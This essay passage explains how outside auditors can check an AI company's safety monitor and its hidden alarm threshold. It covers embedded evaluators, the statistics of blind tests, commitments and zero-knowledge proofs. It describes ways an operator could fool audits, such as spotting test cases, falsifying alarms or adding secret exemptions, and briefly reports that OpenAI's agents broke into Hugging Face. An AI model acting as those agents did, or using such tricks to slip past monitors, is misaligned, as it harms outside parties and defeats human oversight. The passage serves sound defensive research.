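In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company let outside evaluators work inside it, and he committed Anthropic to the plan at once. Under the pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would have continuous "employee-like access", check whether the company kept its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei compared them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment for OpenAI. Later that month, both companies and four others signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

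Evaluators had their own reasons to want this access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, including whether its monitors cover every place it uses the model. Someone who tests only the finished product can't find that out.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments.

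OpenAI named four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The company's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, lists monitoring systems and source code among the things assessors may see. According to details quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look at monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI for a separate assessment of the monitors. That assessment would come closest to an audit of a hidden threshold. But the first phase concentrates on models in training and internal use, so the thresholds that flag customers' accounts, which O'Leary promised to reassess after the Tumbler Ridge killings, seem to fall outside it.

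Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of these agreements in detail. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing some of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on every request for more access. It may ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whereas under the EU's rules they would go to a regulator. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

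Apollo Research has more time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that it has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's agreement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, does not let OpenAI request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The assessors can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, they may disclose that it declined.

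Critics consider this much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that assessors could speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI had approved and that none of them could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also includes OpenAI's reply that assessors could ask to speak with other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. For an audit of a single threshold, internal messages matter less than the running system and its logs, but an auditor might learn from the messages that somebody raised the threshold during a busy week.

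### When the auditor is the weak point

An auditor may leak the threshold. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls the underlying difficulty the copy problem: once someone has received information, its owner has no technical means of controlling what they do with it. Attackers also target auditors. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An operator can limit how many people know the threshold, but after a leak it has few other approved thresholds to switch to.

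A safer arrangement is for auditors to inspect a small program that compares the live threshold with the band and shows only "inside" or "outside", so they never see the threshold itself. But they have to trust that the program they inspected is the one that ran, and they cannot test cases just above and below the threshold.

Auditors may also be too close to the company. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade auditors' independence on a second scale from 0 to 3. Self-review scores 0, review by another team in the same organisation scores 1, and review by an outside firm that the audited company pays scores 2. To score 3, an auditor must be appointed and paid by another party and have enforceable rights of access. Accenture, which Anthropic chose as an embedded evaluator, would not score 3. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI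 and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

Auditors can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they audit. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He concludes that METR is not independent enough to check Anthropic. That may be too harsh on an organisation that publishes its conflicts, but he is right that accountants have to meet a stricter standard. Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Rotating auditors, as under the EU's ten-year limit, helps against ties that build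 up slowly, but a new team then has to learn the system, and more people learn the threshold.

An honest audit can still fail if the auditors lack skill or time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that they initially had two days on site and ended up with six. The researchers had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as much worse than that of human researchers.

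The obvious remedy is a second auditor, but it works only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each overlooks a certain fault with probability $p$, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$. The probability that both overlook it is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If each auditor has a probability $p = 0.2$ of missing the fault, two independent auditors both miss it 4% of the time. This rises to 12% at a correlation of 0.5 and 20% at a correlation of 1, where the second auditor adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander use this formula for AI systems that check other AI systems, but it also applies to people. Two teams that use the same AI model to read the logs may well overlook the same things, so an authority that pays for two audits should choose teams with different methods and tools.

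An operator can also get rid of an auditor or make the work impossible. Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. An operator's employees can be vulnerable too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn of 2026 for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to tell an auditor about an unapproved change.

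Voluntary agreements discourage obstruction mainly through publicity. For example, Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. That makes obstruction embarrassing, but a company under enough pressure may obstruct the audit anyway.

A legal duty gives more protection. Illinois Senate Bill 315 includes an audit requirement for AI developers, and a developer under such a requirement cannot simply stop having audits. But an auditor also needs a right to see the live system and protection from dismissal by the company. GAO has a version of this protection, because its head serves a fixed 15-year term and Congress holds the power of removal. The TSA cannot dismiss GAO, which has kept the same recommendation open since 2019.

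### The auditor's word

None of this lets the public check the result. A report that the threshold was in the approved band all year reads the same whether the auditors did thorough work, missed a change or lied. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. An overseer who is allowed to see the secret is another party who could misuse it, and who therefore needs oversight too.

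Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could re-examine a sample of audits and punish auditors who were careless or dishonest. This would give auditors a strong reason to be truthful, which may be enough for many monitors. But the public would still have to trust the new body, and a few more people would know the threshold.

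## Testing the monitor without seeing the threshold

Auditors who never learn the threshold cannot leak it. In a blind test, they send the monitor cases they know to be harmful or harmless, and they see either which cases raise an alarm or only the totals. They use these results to estimate the miss rate and the false alarm rate. Programmers call this black-box testing because the testers see the inputs and outputs but not the monitor's inner workings.

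Counting real alarms also avoids the interpolation error that *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* found in published code. With direct counts, the false alarm rate changed for 19 of 21 classifiers.

### How many cases the auditors need

The authority allows the invented monitor to miss at most 5% of harmful cases. If the monitor missed exactly 5%, each harmful case would raise an alarm with probability 0.95, and $n$ independent cases would all raise one with probability $0.95^n$. For 59 cases, this is 4.8%. So if 59 harmful cases all raise an alarm, the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%. This means that the test would pass a monitor with a higher miss rate less than one time in 20, not that this particular monitor has a 95% chance of complying.

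If the auditors are willing to accept one miss, they need enough cases to satisfy

$$0.95^n+n\,(0.05)\,(0.95)^{n-1}\le 0.05$$

and the smallest such number is 93. To support a false alarm rate of at most 1%, they need 299 harmless cases without a single alarm, since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05.

Now suppose that the auditors test 200 harmful cases and the monitor misses 4. The observed miss rate is 2%, but the true rate may be higher. Its upper bound is the rate $p$ at which 4 or fewer misses would have a probability of only 5%:

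$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{200}{k}p^k(1-p)^{200-k}=0.05$$

The solution is about 4.5%, so the monitor passes. A fifth miss would have pushed the bound above 5%.

The monitor was lucky. In the authority's tests, it missed 4% of harmful cases at its threshold of 62, so 200 cases should produce about 8 misses. Small tests often fail a monitor that complies:

| Cases tested | Errors allowed | Chance that the monitor passes at a threshold of 62 |
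|---|---|---|
| 59 harmful | 0 | 9% |
| 93 harmful | 1 | 11% |
| 200 harmful | 4 | 10% |
| 299 harmless | 0 | 30% |
| 3,000 harmless | 20 | 99% |

Harmless cases are usually plentiful, so the auditors can use more of them. The miss rate is harder to test because 4% is difficult to distinguish from 5%. The auditors need about 2,700 harmful cases to give this monitor a four-in-five chance of passing. An operator facing a smaller test has a reason to lower the threshold. At a threshold of 55, the monitor misses only 2% of harmful cases and would pass the 200-case test 63% of the time, but it would raise more false alarms than the operator's costs justify.

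A test of 2,700 cases is large enough that it can reveal roughly where the threshold is. It would measure a miss rate of 4% to within about 0.75 percentage points. If the cases resembled those in the authority's tests, auditors with the authority's table could work out that the threshold was between about 59 and 64.

Auditors need fewer test cases if they check the results as they arrive. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) does this for auditors who can see only a classifier's decisions. Suppose the auditors want to distinguish a miss rate of 10% from one of 4%. A miss is 2.5 times as likely at the higher rate, and an alarm is 0.94 times as likely. The auditors multiply the factors for each successive case and stop when the product reaches 19 (the monitor fails) or 1/19 (it passes). This gives the wrong answer about 5% of the time. On average it takes roughly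 105 cases if the miss rate is 4% and 80 if it is 10%, while an equally reliable test of fixed size needs about 185. The auditors must set the stopping rule in advance. If they ran an ordinary test and stopped whenever the result looked good, they would pass too many bad monitors.

### Very low error rates

Some operators aim for far fewer false alarms than 1%. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for planning the size of a test. To measure a false alarm rate $p$ with a margin of $r$ times its own size, the auditors need about

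$$n\approx\frac{4}{r^2p}$$

harmless cases. The rule comes from setting two standard errors, $2\sqrt{p/n}$, equal to $rp$. For a margin of a quarter, a rate of 1% takes 6,400 cases and a rate of 0.1% takes 64,000. In both tests the auditors should expect 64 false alarms, because the precision depends on the number of errors they see.

*IdeaLens* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-generated ideas in long texts, applies a looser standard. It sets a threshold only where the expected number of false alarms is at least 25, which gives a margin of 40% by Berlin's rule. With 80,000 human-written documents, the lowest possible target for the false alarm rate is 0.03%.

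Even a large test may leave the false alarm rate uncertain. Berlin set a fraud detector's threshold to raise false alarms on 0.01% of legitimate card payments, then tested the detector on 139,315 new ones. It raised 13 false alarms, a rate of 0.0093%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0050% to 0.0160%.

Berlin's method also helps with retraining, which can change what a score of 62 means. After each retraining, the operator rescales the new scores so that each score corresponds to the same false alarm rate as before. Rescaling requires only harmless cases, which change more slowly than attacks. But it doesn't control the miss rate, which the auditors still have to test separately.

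Another recent approach is to average over many possible thresholds. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) averages the share of attacks a classifier catches over false alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, noting that the share at any single low rate is often noisy. This average is a steadier way to compare two scoring programs, but it doesn't give the error rates at the one threshold in use. It also requires scores, which blind auditors don't have.

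The main difficulty in measuring miss rates is finding enough harmful cases. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that 100 known violations are enough to estimate a scanner's catch rate to within 8.5 percentage points if that rate is about 85%, but notes that collecting 100 may be hard if violations are rare. When a single miss could be catastrophic, auditors would need 2,995 harmful cases without a miss to support a miss rate of at most 0.1%. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) addresses such near-zero rates with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates how often future values will lie beyond the most extreme ones observed so far. It notes that a classifier built this way may miss more new cases than estimated.

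### What the alarms cannot show

A failed test does not identify the fault. Suppose that the invented monitor misses 9% of harmful cases. The operator may have raised the threshold to 70, or the threshold may still be 62 and attackers may have learned to write requests that score lower. The false alarm rate can help distinguish these explanations, since about 10 out of 10,000 harmless cases would raise an alarm at 70 and about 40 would at 62. But this comparison is of little use if the operator has also retrained the scoring program. A passed test does not prove that the threshold is in the approved band either, because a threshold outside it, such as 67, can produce acceptable error rates while attackers are clumsy.

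Rare harms are easy to overlook. If one kind of attack makes up 1% of harmful cases, a random sample of 200 contains two such attacks on average, and 13% of samples contain none. The monitor could miss every attack of that kind and still pass. This worry is realistic because the miss rate of Kramár and colleagues' cyberattack classifier varied so widely with the type of attack. To check the 5% limit separately for ten kinds of attack, the auditors need at least 59 cases of each, or 590 in total.

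The results apply only to cases like those in the test. *IdeaLens* warns that a threshold set on one kind of text may give a different false alarm rate on another, and therefore remeasures the rate in every evaluation.

Kroll and colleagues argue that testing can't establish with certainty what a program would do with an untried input. There are usually far too many possible inputs to test, and a program may treat two nearly identical ones very differently. It may even contain a back door, a hidden change that makes it misbehave on inputs known only to an attacker. They cite a back door in Juniper security products that went unnoticed for years despite expert review. An operator could similarly exempt every request containing a certain code word from the monitor, and a blind test would almost certainly miss the exemption. If two similar requests get different results, the auditors can't tell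 whether someone wrote a special rule or the requests fell on opposite sides of the threshold, with scores of, say, 61 and 62.

This objection is strong against any claim about every case, such as the claim that the same threshold applies to all accounts. It is weaker against a claim about an error rate, because a random sample of real events supports a conclusion about the rest even though most possible inputs remain untested.

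### Test cases that the operator cannot recognise

A blind test reveals little if the operator knows which cases are tests. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a Reuters report about Meta's public library of the advertisements on its platforms. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scams in the library, then ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found. The regulators saw fewer scams, although Meta had not begun to check its advertisements systematically.

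An operator may need to falsify very few answers to pass. If the hypothetical monitor actually missed 20 of the 200 test cases, the operator could pass by falsely reporting alarms on 16 of those 20.

Auditors can best protect the test by mixing their cases into live traffic. They open ordinary accounts and send requests that look like those of other customers. The operator then can't treat the tests differently without treating customers differently too, and the test covers the system that customers use. The auditors should write new cases each time, because the operator may have trained the monitor on old ones.

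If alarms are silent during a live test, the auditors have to ask the operator which test cases raised one, so the operator should commit to its alarm records before learning which cases were tests. Any live test also needs someone who can stop a reviewer from reporting a test account to the police.

If the operator must know about the test, the auditors can include canaries, which are cases whose normal outcome they already know, for instance because they have sent them through ordinary accounts and seen whether the monitor blocked them. Godinot and colleagues calculate the probability of catching an operator who falsifies $m$ of $n$ answers as

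$$1-\left(1-\frac{q\,m}{n}\right)^k$$

where $k$ is the number of canaries and $q$ is the probability that the operator doesn't recognise a canary as one. With 16 falsified answers out of 200 and 20 perfectly disguised canaries, the auditors catch the operator 81% of the time. If the operator recognises half the canaries, this falls to 56%.

Godinot and colleagues also propose hiding the test in a larger set of cases. Suppose the auditors and the operator agree on 2,000 cases. The operator records the monitor's answer to each one and sends the auditors a digest, a code computed from all the answers that lets them check later that none has changed. The auditors then look up the 200 answers they want by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading database entries without revealing to the database's owner which ones were read. Godinot and colleagues prove that an operator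 who can't tell which answers count has to falsify many more of them, which makes detection more likely. But the operator could still lower the threshold for all 2,000 cases, and the auditors would need canaries to notice.

Auditors can also compare the answers with what they already expect, an approach that *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) develops. When the authority tested the invented monitor, a threshold low enough to miss only 1% of harmful cases raised false alarms on 2.1% of harmless ones. If the monitor now seems to miss 1% and raise false alarms on 0.1%, either the operator has greatly improved the scoring program or some of the answers are false.

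Real events can supplement the test cases, but somebody has to judge which were harmful. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reduces this work by ranking a monitor's alarms by how likely they are to be false. On 4,054 alarms about AI agents, of which 638 were false, its method found 42.4% more of the false ones than an earlier method when reviewers checked only the top 5% of the ranking. The alarms at the top are not a random sample, so reviewers can't use them to estimate the false alarm rate. The ranking also can't find harmful events that the monitor missed, because those raised no alarm.

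### Testing more than once

An operator whose monitor fails the test will want to try again. A monitor that misses exactly 5% of harmful cases has a 4.8% chance of passing the 59-case test. If the operator can repeat the test 20 times with fresh cases and report only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 63%. The auditors therefore have to fix the number of attempts in advance and count the failed ones.

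Reusing the same cases creates a different problem. An operator who adjusts the monitor after each result will keep the changes that happened to help on those cases, even without trying to cheat. The score improves, but the monitor's performance on other cases may not. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues compare how many test cases are needed to avoid this. If the auditors choose all their questions in advance, the number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. If each question depends on earlier answers, the cautious approach is to use new cases every time, so 100 questions take 100 times as many cases as one. Adding random noise to each answer reduces this growth to roughly the square root of the number of questions.

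Machine learning competitions face the same problem. Competitors submit answers to a set of questions, and a public leaderboard shows how well each submission did on a hidden part of the set. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how to exploit the leaderboard without knowing anything about the subject. The attacker submits many lists of random yes/no answers, keeps those that the leaderboard scores as more than half right, and combines them by majority vote. In a simulation with 4,000 hidden answers, the combined list scored much better than chance on the leaderboard of Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, but it was right only about half the time on 8,000 other questions.

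Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a result only if it is clearly better than the best one so far. Applied to a monitor's miss rate, it works like this:

1. The auditors choose a step size, such as one percentage point. There is no best result yet.
2. They measure the miss rate of each new version on the hidden cases.
3. If it is lower than the best published result by more than one step, they round it to the nearest step and publish it as the new best.
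4. Otherwise, they publish the old best again.

Suppose three versions of the monitor miss 6.2%, 5.6% and 4.7% of the hidden cases. The auditors publish 6% for the first two versions and 5% for the third. The operator never learns that the second version did slightly better than the first, so they can't base further changes on small differences that may be due to chance.

With $n$ hidden cases and $k$ submissions, the largest error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows no faster than $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$, whatever strategy the competitors use. Increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by about 1.26. Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates the step size from the data. When they applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, the ranking stayed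 almost the same. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds, so auditors should treat an operator's subsidiaries as one participant.

The Ladder suits an operator who is still developing a monitor, but not one whose monitor is already in use, because it never reports that performance has got worse. If the miss rate rose from 5% to 9%, the auditors would keep publishing 5%.

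Dwork and colleagues offer a procedure that lets auditors report unfavorable results. The operator states the error rate it measured on its own cases, and the auditors compare it with the rate on their hidden cases. If the two are close, the auditors confirm the operator's figure and reveal nothing else. If not, they publish a noisy estimate of the true rate. The auditors can reuse the hidden cases for a very large number of questions as long as the operator's figures are seldom wrong.

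### An alarm for the monitor itself

Auditors who watch a monitor in use may need only one answer each week, namely whether it misses too much. The "above threshold" procedure provides this answer while revealing very little about the test cases. It comes from differential privacy, a branch of computer science that limits what published results reveal about any single record. A procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two sets of records $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results $O$,

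$$\Pr[M(S)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S')\in O]$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that changing one record hardly affects the results. Here the records are the hidden test cases, and the "threshold" in the procedure's name is the number of misses that the authority allows, which can be public. To avoid confusion with the monitor's own threshold, call it the limit. *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020) sets out these steps:

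1. Add random noise to the limit once, and keep the result secret.
2. At each test, count the misses and add fresh noise to the count.
3. If the noisy count is below the noisy limit, answer "no" and carry on.
4. If it reaches the noisy limit, answer "yes" and stop.

The noise usually comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero, with scale $2/\varepsilon$ for the limit and $4/\varepsilon$ for the counts. The privacy guarantee does not weaken, no matter how many times the answer is "no". After a "yes", the auditors can start again with new noise. The number of cases they need grows roughly with $\sqrt{c}\,\log m$, where $m$ is the number of tests and $c$ is the number of "yes" answers they allow for.

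Suppose that the auditors run 10,000 hidden harmful cases through the invented monitor every week for a year. The limit is 500 misses, or 5%, and $\varepsilon$ is 1. With $k$ tests, the procedure is accurate with probability $1-\beta$ to within

$$\frac{8\,(\ln k+\ln(2/\beta))}{\varepsilon}$$

misses. For 52 tests and 95% probability, this is about 61. At a threshold of 62, the monitor misses about 400 cases and the answer is "no". If the operator raises the threshold to 70 for a busy week, the monitor misses about 900 and the answer is "yes". With only 200 test cases, where the limit would be 10 misses, the noise would drown out the result.

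This procedure and the Ladder control only what the answers reveal. An operator who can identify the test cases in the monitor's records can copy them and train on them, so the auditors still have to disguise the test cases or run the test where the operator can't see it.

The noise doesn't hide the monitor's threshold either. Differential privacy protects single test cases, but moving the threshold from 62 to 70 changes the outcome of hundreds. A year of "no" answers would suggest that the miss rate never rose much above 5.6%. Outsiders could then use the authority's table to infer that the threshold had probably stayed below about 66. They would learn almost as much from a public report that the threshold was in the approved band.

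## Proving facts about a hidden threshold with commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A blind test can't show whether the threshold is in the approved band, and when auditors read the setting themselves, everyone else has to trust their report. Cryptography can solve both problems. The operator publishes a code that fixes the threshold without revealing it, then proves facts about the threshold. Anyone can check these proofs, including people who trust neither the operator nor the auditors.

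### Hashes and commitments

Auditors can use a short code called a hash to check that nobody has altered a scoring program. A hash is typically 256 bits long, whatever the size of the file. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. An operator that publishes the hash of its scoring program today therefore can't pass off a different program as the same one next year.

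If the operator published the hash of 62 alone, an adversary could find the threshold by hashing every possible value from 1 to 100 and seeing which result matched. The operator can prevent this by hashing 62 together with a long random number that it keeps secret. The result is called a commitment. It is hiding, which means that outsiders learn nothing about the threshold from it, and binding, which means that the operator can't later claim it stood for another threshold. To open the commitment, the operator reveals both numbers, and anyone can check them by repeating the calculation. Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment to a document in a sealed envelope, except that people can copy it freely and nobody needs to guard it. They suggest publishing it somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.

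Another kind of commitment is more useful here because it allows arithmetic on hidden numbers. It uses two public numbers, $g$ and $h$, and a special multiplication in which everyone divides each result by a fixed prime number and keeps only the remainder. For a threshold $t$ and a random number $r$, the operator publishes

$$C=g^t h^r$$

Suppose the prime is 227, $g$ is 4 and $h$ is 9. The operator's threshold is 62, and it picks 35 as its random number. When divided by 227, $4^{62}$ leaves a remainder of 222, $9^{35}$ leaves 121, and their product leaves 76, so the operator publishes $C = 76$. An outsider can't work back from 76 to 62, because every threshold from 1 to 100 gives 76 when paired with exactly one random number between 0 and 112. For instance, $4^{70}\,9^{25}$ also leaves 76. Even unlimited computing power would not reveal which threshold the operator used.

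The operator could use this to cheat by opening 76 as a threshold of 70, but only if it knew that 9 is the remainder of $4^{46}$, which it needs to find the random number 25. With numbers this small, anyone can discover that by trial and error. Real systems use numbers so large that no existing computer could do it, and they choose $g$ and $h$ so that nobody knows the relationship in advance. A large enough quantum computer could find the relationship and let a future operator open its commitment falsely, but it still couldn't reveal a threshold from an old commitment.

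### Proving something without showing it

A commitment proves little by itself. Kroll and colleagues point out that an operator may have committed to nonsense, or may refuse to open the commitment. Opening it also exposes the threshold. A zero-knowledge proof, an idea from 1985, avoids this exposure by showing that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else.

A standard illustration of a zero-knowledge proof uses two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to your colour-blind friend. You want to prove that the balls differ without revealing which is which. Your friend holds them behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and you say whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and you would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, your friend is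 convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

Zero-knowledge proofs about numbers rely on unpredictable questions that someone who knows the secret can always answer and someone who doesn't will almost certainly get wrong. Researchers have designed a physical version for checking nuclear warheads.

### Showing that the threshold is in the band

The operator uses a range proof to show that the threshold is in the approved band. Since $C = g^{62}h^r$, dividing $C$ by $g^{62}$ leaves $h^r$, and the operator knows $r$. Dividing $C$ by $g^{61}$ or $g^{63}$ leaves a number that the operator can't express as a power of $h$. So the operator has to prove that it knows the power of $h$ that equals at least one of the 11 numbers from $C/g^{55}$ to $C/g^{65}$, without revealing which one.

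For a single number $D = h^r$, the exchange goes like this:

1. The operator picks a random number $k$ and sends $A=h^k$.
2. The auditor replies with a random challenge $e$.
3. The operator sends $z=k+er$.
4. The auditor checks that $h^z=A\,D^e$.

An operator who didn't know $r$ could prepare an answer to at most one challenge, because anyone with answers to two challenges for the same $A$ could calculate $r$. The auditor learns nothing about $r$, because the random $k$ masks it.

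Someone who knew the challenge in advance could fake the exchange by choosing $z$ first and then setting $A = h^z/D^e$. In the range proof, the operator fakes the exchange this way for ten of the 11 numbers, choosing their challenges itself. The auditor then sends one overall challenge, and the 11 challenges must add up to it. Since the operator has already fixed ten of them, it cannot choose the last, and can answer it only if it knows that exponent. The auditor cannot tell which of the 11 exchanges is real. An operator whose threshold was 67 would not know any of the 11 exponents and could not complete the proof.

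The auditor doesn't have to take part. The operator can compute the overall challenge by hashing its own opening messages, because it can't predict or control the hash. The proof is then a file that anyone can check.

This method suits a narrow band. For a wide band, the operator can prove that $t-55$ and $65-t$ are both non-negative by writing each in binary and proving that every digit is 0 or 1. This also works if the band is secret. The authority publishes commitments to the lower and upper limits and gives the operator the limits themselves, and the operator proves that its threshold lies between them. The public can verify the proof without learning the lower limit, which would reveal a safe score to an adversary.

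### Proving the error rates

The range proof says nothing about misses. To test for them, the auditors wait until the operator has committed to both the threshold and the scoring program, and then send it 200 harmful cases. The operator proceeds as follows:

1. It commits to the score of each case and proves that the committed program produced that score.
2. For each case, it commits to a 1 if the score is at least $t$ and a 0 otherwise, and proves with range proofs that it chose correctly.
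3. It multiplies these 200 commitments together. Because $g^a h^r\times g^b h^s=g^{a+b}h^{r+s}$, the product is a commitment to the total number of alarms.
4. It proves that this total is at least 190, or 95% of the cases.

The auditors learn that the monitor caught at least 95% of their cases, but not which ones it missed. They don't need to disguise their test cases, as they would in a blind test, because even an operator that knows it is being tested can only produce a valid proof with the program and threshold it has already committed to.

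A monitor that misses 6% of harmful cases would still pass this test about a third of the time, so the auditors should require 196 alarms, as in a blind test of the same size. They also need a separate proof for harmless cases.

Each of these proofs also answers a yes/no question about the threshold. An auditor who knew that one case scored 61 could send 200 copies of it and learn from the result whether the threshold was above 61. In *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022) warn that parties who agree on a series of checks must consider what all the checks reveal together. The authority could guard against this by approving how the auditors choose their cases.

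### A proof with every decision

So far, the operator has only proved things about the committed threshold, and the monitor could be using a different one. Kroll and colleagues solve this with separate commitments to the rule, the facts of a case and the decision. The operator proves that applying the rule to the facts gives the decision. For a monitor, the rule consists of the threshold inside $C$ and the committed scoring program. If alarms are silent, the operator keeps the decision hidden in its commitment, so customers can't learn from the proof whether they triggered an alarm.

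This would expose the operator who secretly raised the threshold to 70 for a busy week. Of that week's 100,000 events, about 309 raised no alarm because of the change. The operator can't produce a valid proof for any of them, because they should have raised an alarm under the threshold inside $C$. If proving every decision takes too much computation, the auditors can demand proofs for a random sample. A sample of 1,000 events from that week has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 309.

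Secret exemptions are harder to rule out. The operator could leave a favoured account's events out of its records, and the account's owner would be unlikely to report the missing proofs. The auditors therefore need an independent count of events, for instance from billing records. Everyone also has to check the proofs against the same published commitment $C$, because an operator who gave different customers different commitments could apply a different threshold to each.

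| Step | Claim that it settles |
|---|---|
| Publishing $C$ | None yet, but the operator can no longer change the number unnoticed |
| Range proof | The threshold inside $C$ is an approved one |
| Proof on the auditors' cases | That threshold achieves the required error rates on cases like these |
| Proof with each decision | The threshold in use is the one inside $C$, applies to all recorded cases alike and has not changed |

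The operator can still make approved changes by publishing a new commitment with a new range proof. The public can then see when the threshold may have changed, but not whether it went up or down.

### From written rules to learned models

Kroll and colleagues had official decisions in mind, such as tax audits and the US lottery for immigrant visas. They did not measure their method's efficiency, but they warned that it can be poor for some uses.

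*AUDIT* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to electronic surveillance by US law enforcement. Courts often seal surveillance orders and forbid technology companies to tell the users concerned, so that suspects don't find out. This secrecy also makes abuse hard to detect. In the proposed system, judges, law enforcement agencies and companies publish commitments to what they do in each case, and prove in zero knowledge that their actions are consistent. They also compute overall statistics together without showing each other their figures. Frankle and colleagues built a version that follows the hierarchy of the courts, and found it efficient enough for the whole federal judiciary.

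Proving facts about a monitor built by machine learning is harder, because its rule may consist of millions of learned numbers, called weights, and the proof has to cover every calculation that uses them. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system that works in two stages. The developer first commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on this data produced these weights. Later, anyone can propose a calculation on the data or weights, such as a check for copyrighted material, and the developer publishes the result with a proof that it is correct.

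ZkAudit uses zk-SNARKs, a family of proofs that are short and quick to check even for very long calculations. In Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' tests, proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, while checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. An audit cost as little as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. ZkAudit keeps the model's weights secret but reveals its architecture, meaning how its calculations are arranged.

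Auditors may not care how an operator trained its safety monitor. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) prove only how a finished model performs on a set of test cases. Each proof includes a hash of the weights, so a customer can later check that the same model produced the answer they received. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the proofs for the full test set totalled less than 100 megabytes.

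South and colleagues describe several ways to publish such results. The simplest is to bundle all the individual proofs, but the bundle shows the model's answer in every case, which for a monitor could reveal the alarm threshold. A further proof can combine the individual results and release only the overall accuracy, but this requires more computation and gives auditors more code to examine.

They also suggest that operators "predict, then prove", so that the model answers at once and the proof follows seconds or minutes later. A monitor could then block an attack without waiting for the proof, although the proof could not undo a mistaken block.

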